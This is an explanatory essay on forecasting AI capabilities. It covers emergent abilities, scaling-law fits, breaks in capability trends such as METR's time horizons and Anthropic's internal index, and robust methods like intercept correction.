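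In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when a model moves from one group to the other. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, the model received a sequence of numbers followed by the beginning of the same sequence, and had to give the next number.

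All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this. Some of the smaller models learned it too, but others of the same size never did. The models that learned it did so at different times depending on the seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

All-or-nothing marking can't explain this result. Baherwani and colleagues also tracked the probability the model assigned to the correct token, which can rise by any amount. It stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

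Changes in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one, seem to have caused the jump. Before it, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, some focused on the previous token and others on the token to copy. Baherwani and colleagues call such patterns sparse because only a few earlier tokens matter.

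To test whether these attention patterns caused the jump, the researchers took the copy of the model saved just before it and inserted the patterns from just after it. Changing 16 attention heads recovered most of the improvement. The researchers had picked the 16 heads that helped most when changed one at a time, so some improvement was to be expected. But they changed nothing else in the model, which is good evidence that attention had limited the model's performance. They found the same behaviour in three other tasks, including one where the model had to work out which person a sentence referred to.

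The mechanism was easier to see in an artificial task, in which the model received 16 bits (zeros and ones) and had to predict 16 more, each of which depended on three of the originals. Its loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops. The researchers examined one of the drops and found that two attention heads had just learned which three bits determined one of the outputs. When they steered attention towards the right bits from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

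If a model learns many small skills at different times, that could explain how its overall loss falls smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. Suppose it learns 1,000 such skills, and each lowers its average loss by 0.0001. The loss falls by 0.1 in total, in steps too small to see on a chart.

The success of a given training run is harder to predict. For example, successful models might score 90% on a task and unsuccessful ones 10%. If three seeds in ten succeed at one model size and seven in ten at the next size up, the average score rises from 34% to 66%. This looks like steady progress, but no model scores near either average. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the score jump from 10% to 90%, and a 9% chance of seeing the larger model do worse than the smaller one. The most useful forecast here is a probability of success, but estimating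 it takes many runs, since ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate of 75%.

The largest Pythia model in the study is about one-thirtieth the size of the GPT-3 model that began to do arithmetic, and today's frontier models cost far too much to train ten times over, so it isn't clear how much chance matters in models that large. If success becomes more likely as models grow, the seed may hardly matter for easy skills but still matter for skills that the models can only just learn. A benchmark with many questions would also make the effect of the seed harder to see, because a model may learn to answer different questions at different times.

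### From smooth loss to task scores

Loss is the easiest quantity to predict from scale. The usual formula is

loss = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

where p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers estimate the other values from small models.

A larger model may seem to depart from a trend because researchers drew the trend wrongly from smaller models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the resulting curve on models with up to 268 million. The outcome depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings. With four combinations of settings at each size, no curve was visible. With 64 the curve was clear but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to poor settings, so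 a badly tuned experiment distorts the points at the start of the curve.

Next, the forecaster has to get from loss to a task score, which is often harder. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) examined one reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer. A multiple-choice mark also depends on the probabilities of the particular wrong answers on offer. For example:

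| Model | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | Wrong |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.25 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.24 | 0.22 | Right |

The mark stays the same when the probability of the correct answer rises tenfold from the small model to the medium one, but changes when that probability then rises by a fifth. To predict that change, a forecaster would also need to know how the wrong answer's probability changes with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each step in converting probabilities to a score weakened the statistical relationship with scale.

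On many tasks, performance doesn't follow a smooth curve as models grow. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lourie in which performance scaled reliably on as few as 39% of tasks. On some of the others, larger models do worse, or scores fall and then recover. Lourie and colleagues note that well-chosen metrics reduce this irregularity but don't remove it, as one would expect if it comes partly from how answers are scored and partly from the models.

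They are more optimistic about comparisons between models trained on the same data. They point to a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that such models have matching abilities when their losses match, even if the models differ in size or design. If this holds, a researcher can test a design with little effort by measuring its loss. But researchers still have to find out which abilities come with a loss that no model has reached. After OpenAI published its losses, Mowshowitz quoted the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. A new training dataset can also change the relationship between loss and abilities, and developers have good reason to improve their data.

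### Fitting a bend in the curve

If a scaling curve bends, a more flexible formula might follow it. Ethan Caballero and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. With a single bend it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error rate or loss, x is the scale, and a is the level y eventually approaches. On a logarithmic chart, the curve has a slope of −c₀ well before the bend and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. The bend is at d, and f sets how gradual it is. Each additional bracket adds another bend. The formula can describe many shapes that an ordinary power law can't, including curves where performance gets worse before it improves.

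The formula can predict a bend only if the bend already has a detectable effect on the results of smaller models. Suppose c₁ is 0.4 and the bend is at a scale of 1,000. If the bend is gradual, with f at 2, the last bracket already lowers the curve by about 7% at a scale of 10 and by 20% at 100. With enough accurate results, a researcher could detect that before reaching the bend. If the bend is sharp, with f at 0.2, the effect at a scale of 100 is less than one part in a million. No experiment could distinguish that from noise, and countless curves with different bends, or none, would fit the data equally well.

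A forecaster therefore needs data close to a sharp bend, preferably on both sides of it. Adding terms to the formula can't replace that data, and it makes fitting noise easier, especially with only a handful of models.

### Fine-tuning small models to look ahead

Researchers can also look for signs of an ability that ordinary tests don't yet reveal. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine (2024) tried this by fine-tuning models, which means training them further, in this case on examples of the task. They found that fine-tuned models began to do better than guessing at a smaller scale than models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the smaller the scale at which this happened.

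The researchers used this pattern to forecast when a model would manage the task without fine-tuning. They fitted a curve to results from small models, relating the number of training examples to the computing power needed to beat guessing, and extended it towards very few examples. As a simplified example, suppose a model needs 1 unit of computing power with 10,000 examples and 2 units with 1,000. If the requirement doubles each time the number of examples falls tenfold, a model would need 4 units with 100 examples and 8 with ten.

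They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already shown the jump, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

This is progress, since the small models' scores alone would have revealed nothing. But four times is a short distance compared with the cases Wei and colleagues described, in which scores stayed near zero while computing power rose by several factors of ten. The method also requires someone to choose a task and collect examples of it, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to look for. If evaluators have already identified a dangerous ability, fine-tuning a small model may be worthwhile even without the forecast, because if the model learns the task from a few hundred examples, the ability is probably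 not far off.

### The same loss with different abilities

These methods all assume that developers go on training models in roughly the same way. Reinforcement learning broke that assumption. According to Lorica, it produced much of the gap in capability between GPT-4o (127) and o3 (149), whose pretraining losses were similar. (Epoch AI's own table puts o3 slightly lower, at about 147.)

Anyone who had learned the relationship between loss and ability from earlier models would have predicted an ability of about 127 for o3, which is 22 points too low, even if they had predicted the loss perfectly. On a benchmark like ARC-AGI, with the difficulty and slope given earlier, a model with an ability of 127 should score about 2% and a model at 149 about 68%.

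This looks much more like a location shift than the ten-token example does. Developers had changed how they produced models, and the average ability at a given loss had changed with it. The forecaster would have made the same kind of error for each new reasoning model until they re-estimated the relationship. OpenAI had also announced that it was training its models differently, so even without the surprising score, an observer could have known that the old relationship was in doubt, though not how large the shift would be.

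Re-estimating the relationship once would not have been enough. When OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching change, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a research note, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. The explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

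Rules based on loss could shift the relationship between loss and ability again. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. If they did, models at the agreed limit would become more capable after regulators or companies had chosen it.

### How large is a jump?

Calling a gain of 22 points large assumes that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Weight works this way, since adding a kilogram to 5 kilograms is the same increase as adding it to 50. Nobody has shown that any measure of AI capability does. Scores may rank models reliably without measuring how much better one is than another.

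If the time horizon goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight, for example, the last step adds four hours, as many as all the progress before it. But every step is equal when progress is counted in doublings. The data don't determine whether hours or doublings are the right measure of ability.

Even doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI to curve. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AI ability improved at a constant pace, the time horizon would seem to surge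 as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range, and a forecaster could mistake this for a change in the trend.

The ECI has a similar weakness because its formula converts scores to capability with one particular S-shaped curve, the logistic. On a single benchmark, this makes the gain from 50% to 88% about as large as the gain from 88% to 98%. The curve derived from the normal distribution is also common and has a very similar shape, but it would make the second gain about a quarter smaller than the first. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made a related criticism of mental tests, arguing that psychologists assume equal units without showing that the trait being tested has them.

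Capability could be measured by something people care about directly, such as the monetary value of the work a model can do. Money has equal units, at least for the person paying. But this value also depends on prices, competition and how well firms use the model, so it may change even when the model's ability has not.

Some conclusions don't depend on equal intervals. Any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher preserves the order of models, so o3 still ranks above GPT-4o on the index. Rescaling also doesn't affect forecasts of concrete results, such as whether a model will solve at least 60% of a fixed set of problems or produce a working program nine times out of ten. If the prediction interval was 166 to 176 and the model scores 180, the score is still outside the interval after any such rescaling.

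The choice of scale still affects which forecast people make, because a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down depend most on this choice, since stretching part of the scale can make steady progress appear to do either.

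## Breaks in the trend of AI capability over time

Extending the trend in past AI releases into the future assumes that progress will continue at the same pace. But several broad measures of capability began to rise faster in 2024, and progress in some companies' models may have sped up again in late 2025 or 2026. A stretched scale can make steady progress look like acceleration, but this is less likely to explain the 2024 change because it appears on measures built in different ways.

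### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures. Two were the ECI and METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon so that steady doubling would appear as a straight line. Epoch AI built the other two measures with a method similar to the ECI's. One combined several mathematics benchmarks, including the very difficult FrontierMath, and the other used WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks.

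The researchers then fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Assumption about the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Global linear | It never changes |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models and other models each improve at their own constant pace |
| Piecewise linear | It is constant, or changes once at a date chosen by the fitting procedure |
| Log-augmented linear | It rises, but more and more slowly |
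| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | It rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | It grows without limit as a particular date approaches |

A more flexible curve nearly always fits the past better. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that an extra parameter always lets someone make the line pass exactly through the last point. Epoch AI dealt with this by testing the curves on models that weren't used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far later models fell from it. It then added the next model to the data, fitted the curves again and repeated the test. The main score was the typical error over the following six months.

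This procedure, expanding-window cross-validation, tests each curve's forecasts from a series of dates, using only the data available at each date. Epoch AI ran it on four versions of the data. One included only models that set a new record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, and one of these filled the gaps between records with straight lines, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

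The reasoning split predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. Economic forecasters would call these changes a location shift and a trend shift, occurring at about the same time. Several of the steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. The choice matters a great deal for long forecasts because the reasoning split continues in a straight line, while the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

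The test fitted the curves only to earlier results, but the people who chose the curves already knew the later ones. By 2026 it was obvious that reasoning models might need a separate trend line. A forecaster in September 2024 had data only from o1-preview and o1-mini, and could have drawn almost any line through them. The study is therefore good evidence that a break occurred, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have measured the new pace at the time.

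WeirdML scores showed no break, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused reinforcement learning on that setting. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that did speed up mainly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Extending the faster trend to work that requires judgement means assuming that the same break happened there.

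### When the pace changed

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the break in the ECI at April 2024, with growth 90% faster afterwards. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, so the April break came about five months too early for reasoning models to have caused it.

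The estimate may be off by a few months, since only a handful of models set records each year. The cause may also predate the first reasoning model. Another commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests that developers were already using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, without yet training models to reason at length. The commenter cites Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering for its time. It and its successor kept up with o1 on that kind of work.

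Epoch AI warns that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers did more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and companies used more computing power on each answer. The date of the break in the ECI trend isn't enough to separate the effects of these changes.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that the doubling time in METR's trend has since fallen further, from seven months to about three and a half, which raises growth from 3.3 times a year to about 10 times. The size of this change depends on the success rate used to measure it. Readers discussing the figures noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons used to rise together but have recently diverged. Someone who needs an AI agent to succeed 80% of the time therefore can't assume that the length of task it can handle is also growing tenfold a year.

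### Forecasts made before the break

If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues estimated, it will reach one month in the second half of 2029. If it instead grows tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, the same calculation gives the middle of 2027. That is well before the paper's range of late 2028 to early 2031, although Kwa and colleagues had warned that the growth rate might change.

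The early errors were much smaller. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reports that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all reached their time horizons one to three months ahead of the seven-month doubling trend. A model that is three months ahead has a time horizon about 35% longer than forecast. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 was far wider than that, so no single result gave forecasters much reason to abandon the trend.

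Four misses in the same direction are more informative. If each model had been equally likely to land above or below the line, the chance of all four landing above it would have been one in sixteen. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because METR tested the models on largely the same tasks. Still, a trend shift would produce repeated errors in one direction.

Many kinds of forecasters made this error. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.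 If FrontierMath had the same slope as ARC-AGI in the ECI formula, that difference would equal about 17 points of capability, or more than a year of progress at 14 points a year.

Specialists in measuring AI progress also underestimated it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. When METR investigated Anthropic that autumn, it estimated a speed-up of about two times.

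### A single step or a faster pace

Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI, had risen in a fairly straight line until the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic fitted a trend of 13.6 points a year to eight record-setting models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or five months of progress at the old pace.

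A forecaster then had to decide what to do with the 5.8 points. If they were a one-off step, later models should keep improving by 13.6 points a year from the new, higher level. If they were the first sign of a faster pace, the gap between new models and the old line would keep growing. The two forecasts start close together:

| Time since the surprise | Gain after a one-off step | Gain if the pace has doubled | Difference |
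|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.4 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 months | 6.8 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 year | 13.6 | 27.2 | 13.6 |
| 2 years | 27.2 | 54.4 | 27.2 |

After a year, they differ by a full year of normal progress. After three months, they differ by only 3.4 points, which ordinary variation between models could hide. For comparison, Epoch AI's 90% interval for its index extends about five points to either side.

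Anthropic tried fitting a bent line, and the result depended heavily on where it put the bend. With the bend at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Over the following year, those two lines would separate by nearly 39 points.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. Suppose a model lands 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 a year. If the pace changed a year earlier, progress only had to run at 19.4 points a year to get there. If it changed four months earlier, the new pace must be 31.0, and if it changed two months earlier, 48.4. One surprising model can't reveal both when the pace changed and by how much. (Anthropic's figures differ from these because it fitted its lines to all the models.)

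Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, a difference Anthropic considered within normal variation. This makes Mythos Preview look like an exception, although Opus 4.7 did not set a new record. Opus 4.7 belonged to an established family of models, while Mythos Preview belonged to a new family of apparently larger models. If the Opus models stayed on trend while the larger models started above it, the highest score would jump even if the pace of research had not changed.

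Opus 4.7 was also released too soon to show whether Mythos Preview would speed up Anthropic's later work. It came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, and although Anthropic had probably been using Mythos Preview internally before then, that use had little time to affect Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, and said it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

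### METR's investigation at Anthropic

By the autumn, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and had interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

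METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Since the old pace was 13.6 points a year, the new pace would be between 15 points, which is hardly a break in the trend, and 39.

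METR's estimate also depends on which models it includes, and fell to 1.4 when it included every developer. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't give it much weight in their forecasts.

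Unreleased models matter in the part that METR could publish. Mowshowitz writes that with only public models, one could still argue for a single step at Mythos Preview and no change in pace. The internal models score too high for that, but a step combined with a faster pace remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the data quite well. For a forecaster, the disagreement is fairly small: from an old pace of 13.6 points a year, the new pace would be 22 instead of 26.

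Kaplan published more AECI scores in December, which 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists. They allow a rough check. Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June. Five months at the old pace would bring the next models to 175.6 by November, and five months at double the pace to 181.2. Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November, scored 179.4, and Anthropic's best internal model that month scored 186.3. (机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic's own announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, is from November.)

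The released model is closer to the forecast for a doubled pace, and the internal model is above both forecasts. However, comparing an internal model with a released one exaggerates progress. If Anthropic finishes its models two months before releasing them, plotting a new model at its completion date and older ones at their release dates would put the new one 2.3 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, even if the pace of progress hadn't changed.

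Comparing internal models only with each other avoids this problem. Anthropic's internal models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, a gain of 10.5 points in about three months, or roughly 42 a year. Three models over three months can't establish a rate, for the same reason that Mythos Preview couldn't. But a pure step in April now looks unlikely for Anthropic, because internal models should then have gained only three or four points between August and November.

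### Will the pace keep rising?

The faster pace may be temporary, or progress may accelerate further. METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models will speed up research further, and forecasts that extend the new trend in a straight line will soon be too low.

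Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to double overall progress. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods, which let developers get more from the same compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so in a simple model where experiments and labour matter equally, quadrupling labour only doubles the rate of discovery. AI must therefore make researchers four to nine times as productive to improve methods two to three times as fast.

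Keeping up the new pace is harder than reaching it, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times to account for this, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Anthropic's estimate in the spring had been much more conservative. Staff using Mythos Preview reported being about four times as productive, but the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that improvement, a factor of about 40. If Anthropic was right, even a twelvefold speed-up would not be enough to explain the doubling. Both estimates depend on how much experiments limit research, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of such bottlenecks. The productivity figures are also weak evidence because they are employees' own guesses.

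### One speed-up at each company

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist explains the recent acceleration differently. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist found that the 2024 speed-up came mainly from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast and took the lead on the ECI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

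On this account, each company sped up once, Anthropic later, and the field as a whole did not accelerate a second time. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, which most people attribute to large-scale reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist asks why the same explanation shouldn't apply to Anthropic. If it does, the new pace may hold, but there is no particular reason to expect it to rise again.

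This could also explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers. Suppose Anthropic's pace rose from 15 to 28.5 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If OpenAI had already been raising the best score across all companies by 20 points a year, 28.5 would be only 1.4 times the previous pace.

A total's growth rate can rise even when the growth rates of its parts don't. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of the leading AI companies it tracked, whose combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. For example, if one company starts with a revenue of 90 that triples every year and another starts with 10 that grows tenfold, their combined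 revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

The best score on a capability index is always the leading company's score. When a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one, the trend in the best score therefore bends upward, even though neither company has changed its pace. This can't fully explain the break at Anthropic, where the company's own trend bent, but it is a good reason to plot each company separately before looking for a break in the field as a whole.

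nostalgebraist's explanation and METR's overlap for late 2025, when METR also thinks that causes other than AI were important. They differ about 2026. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration are among the redacted material, so an outsider has little basis for choosing between them. OpenAI's scores favour nostalgebraist slightly. OpenAI also has capable AI agents to help with its research, yet its models' capability scores did not speed up in 2026 as sharply as its pretraining loss fell.

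### Pretraining losses at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's fit to OpenAI's losses has a slope 7.1 times steeper after February 2026, which looks like the clearest trend shift in any of the AI data. METR's uncertainty range for that ratio is roughly 4 to 10, according to 机器之心.

Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for a change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came long before 2026, so it could not have produced the February break, but it could have made the ratio of 7.1 too high. If the new tokeniser produced longer tokens, each would have been harder to predict, so the chart would understate the progress made before 2026 and the old slope would be too shallow.

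gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the bend and disputes what it means. According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 the company had a new model, code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research arriving together. In gw's view, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then made a few larger models with computing power it had not previously been able to use. gw calls this the null hypothesis, meaning the ordinary explanation that others must beat.

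If gw is right, the fairest estimate of the underlying pace is an average over both periods. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. That is about 0.04 a year, nearly twice METR's figure for the slow period and a quarter of its figure for the fast one. The forecasts for November 2027 differ accordingly:

| Assumption | Fall in loss per year | Loss in November 2027 | Typical probability of the correct token |
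|---|---|---|---|
| The pace returns to that of 2022–2025 | 0.022 | 0.74 | 48% |
| The pace settles at the long-run average | 0.04 | 0.72 | 49% |
| The pace since February 2026 continues | 0.156 | 0.61 | 55% |

OpenAI's unreleased November model, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out of their fit, provides a small test. Its loss of 0.732 is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. That improvement would have taken about 16 months at the old pace and a little over two at the new one, so the fast decline had not ended by November. But the model doesn't rule out gw's explanation, which allows for several larger models in quick succession.

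Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published in response to OpenAI's, look quite different. 机器之心 describes a much steeper decline in 2026, but the figures it lists support this only if unreleased models count:

| Models compared | Change in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
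| Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 0.250 to 0.237 | 0.022 |
| Mythos Preview to the best internal model (November 2026) | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

There is hardly any break in the trend among Anthropic's released models. Including its internal model about doubles the pace at which loss falls, but that comparison again mixes a release date with an internal one. The two companies measure loss on different text, so each company's pace can be compared only with its own past. OpenAI's pace rose about sevenfold, and Anthropic's at most about twofold. A backlog of delayed work at OpenAI explains this difference more easily than AI assistance being the main cause at both companies.

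Loss is also a poor indicator of when capability growth sped up. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5 in eight months, a rate of nearly 16 points a year. This was about Anthropic's normal pace at the time, even though pretraining had not improved.

Forecasts based on the size of training runs have a similar problem. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far less, and that better methods had contributed more than larger runs. This fits METR's conclusion that compute growth did not cause the acceleration, so a curve relating capability to training compute would have missed much of that acceleration.

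### Results that would help decide

The competing explanations make different predictions for 2027.

| Explanation | Expected results |
|---|---|
| Anthropic took one step with Mythos Preview | Its new models gain about 13.6 AECI points a year |
| Reinforcement learning sped up Anthropic later than OpenAI | Anthropic's pace stays near double the old one, and OpenAI's capability scores show no second break |
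| AI assistance is speeding up research | The pace keeps rising, and other companies speed up as their own models become equally useful |
| OpenAI released a backlog of pretraining progress | Its loss falls much more slowly once the backlog is used up |

About six months of new models should be enough to distinguish a pace of 13.6 points a year from one twice as fast. Distinguishing a steady doubled pace from one that is still rising will take longer, because the two start with the same slope. Analysts could remove the distortion from mixing internal and released models by dating every model from the end of its training. OpenAI could also publish the training compute behind each of its losses. If the fall in 2026 came mostly from a few much larger runs, that would support gw's explanation, whereas a large improvement at the same compute would point to better methods.

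Better methods could still come from people or from AI. To tell which, a company could give similar research projects to teams with and without its latest model and compare how much each team improves a small test model. This would be more informative than asking employees how much faster they think the latest model makes them.

A slowdown in 2027 would be harder to interpret. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At double the old pace, AECI would rise about three points in six weeks. A forecaster who didn't know about the delay could take a three-point shortfall as evidence that the faster pace had ended.

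## Forecasting methods that recover after a break

A forecaster can stop repeating an error without knowing what caused it. Robust forecasting devices do this by giving more weight to the latest data and less to a level or trend estimated from the whole past. This makes the forecasts noisier, which may not be worthwhile if nothing has changed.

### Adding the latest error to the next forecast

The simplest robust device is intercept correction:

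corrected forecast = model's forecast + (latest outcome − model's forecast of that outcome)

In the earlier example, the mean moved from 50 to 60, and the old model's forecasts were 5 too low in every period. The model forecast 50 for the first period after the shift, and the outcome was 55. For the next period the model forecasts 52.5, and adding the error of 5 gives 57.5, which matches the outcome. The forecaster must keep adding the original model's error, because the corrected forecast's error is now zero, and adding that instead would make the next forecast 5 too low again.

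Another approach is to difference the estimated model, which removes the long-run mean, θ. The model states that y moves to θ + ρ(yₜ − θ), where yₜ is the latest value. Subtracting the same equation for the period before cancels θ and leaves

forecast = yₜ + ρ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

After the outcome of 55, this gives 55 + 0.5 × 5 = 57.5, the same as intercept correction. The two methods always agree, because

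θ + ρ(yₜ − θ) + [yₜ − θ − ρ(yₜ₋₁ − θ)] = yₜ + ρ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

The terms before the square bracket are the model's forecast, and the bracket contains its latest error. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows that the same equality holds for systems of many variables.

Some devices need no model at all. A random walk forecast repeats the latest value, and a double-differenced device repeats the latest change, giving yₜ + (yₜ − yₜ₋₁). Leaving out random noise, the errors in the example are:

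| Period after the shift | Outcome | Original model | Corrected or differenced model | Repeat the latest value | Repeat the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 57.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 58.75 | 5 | 0 | 1.25 | −1.25 |

The differenced model does best because only the mean has moved and its estimate of ρ is still right.

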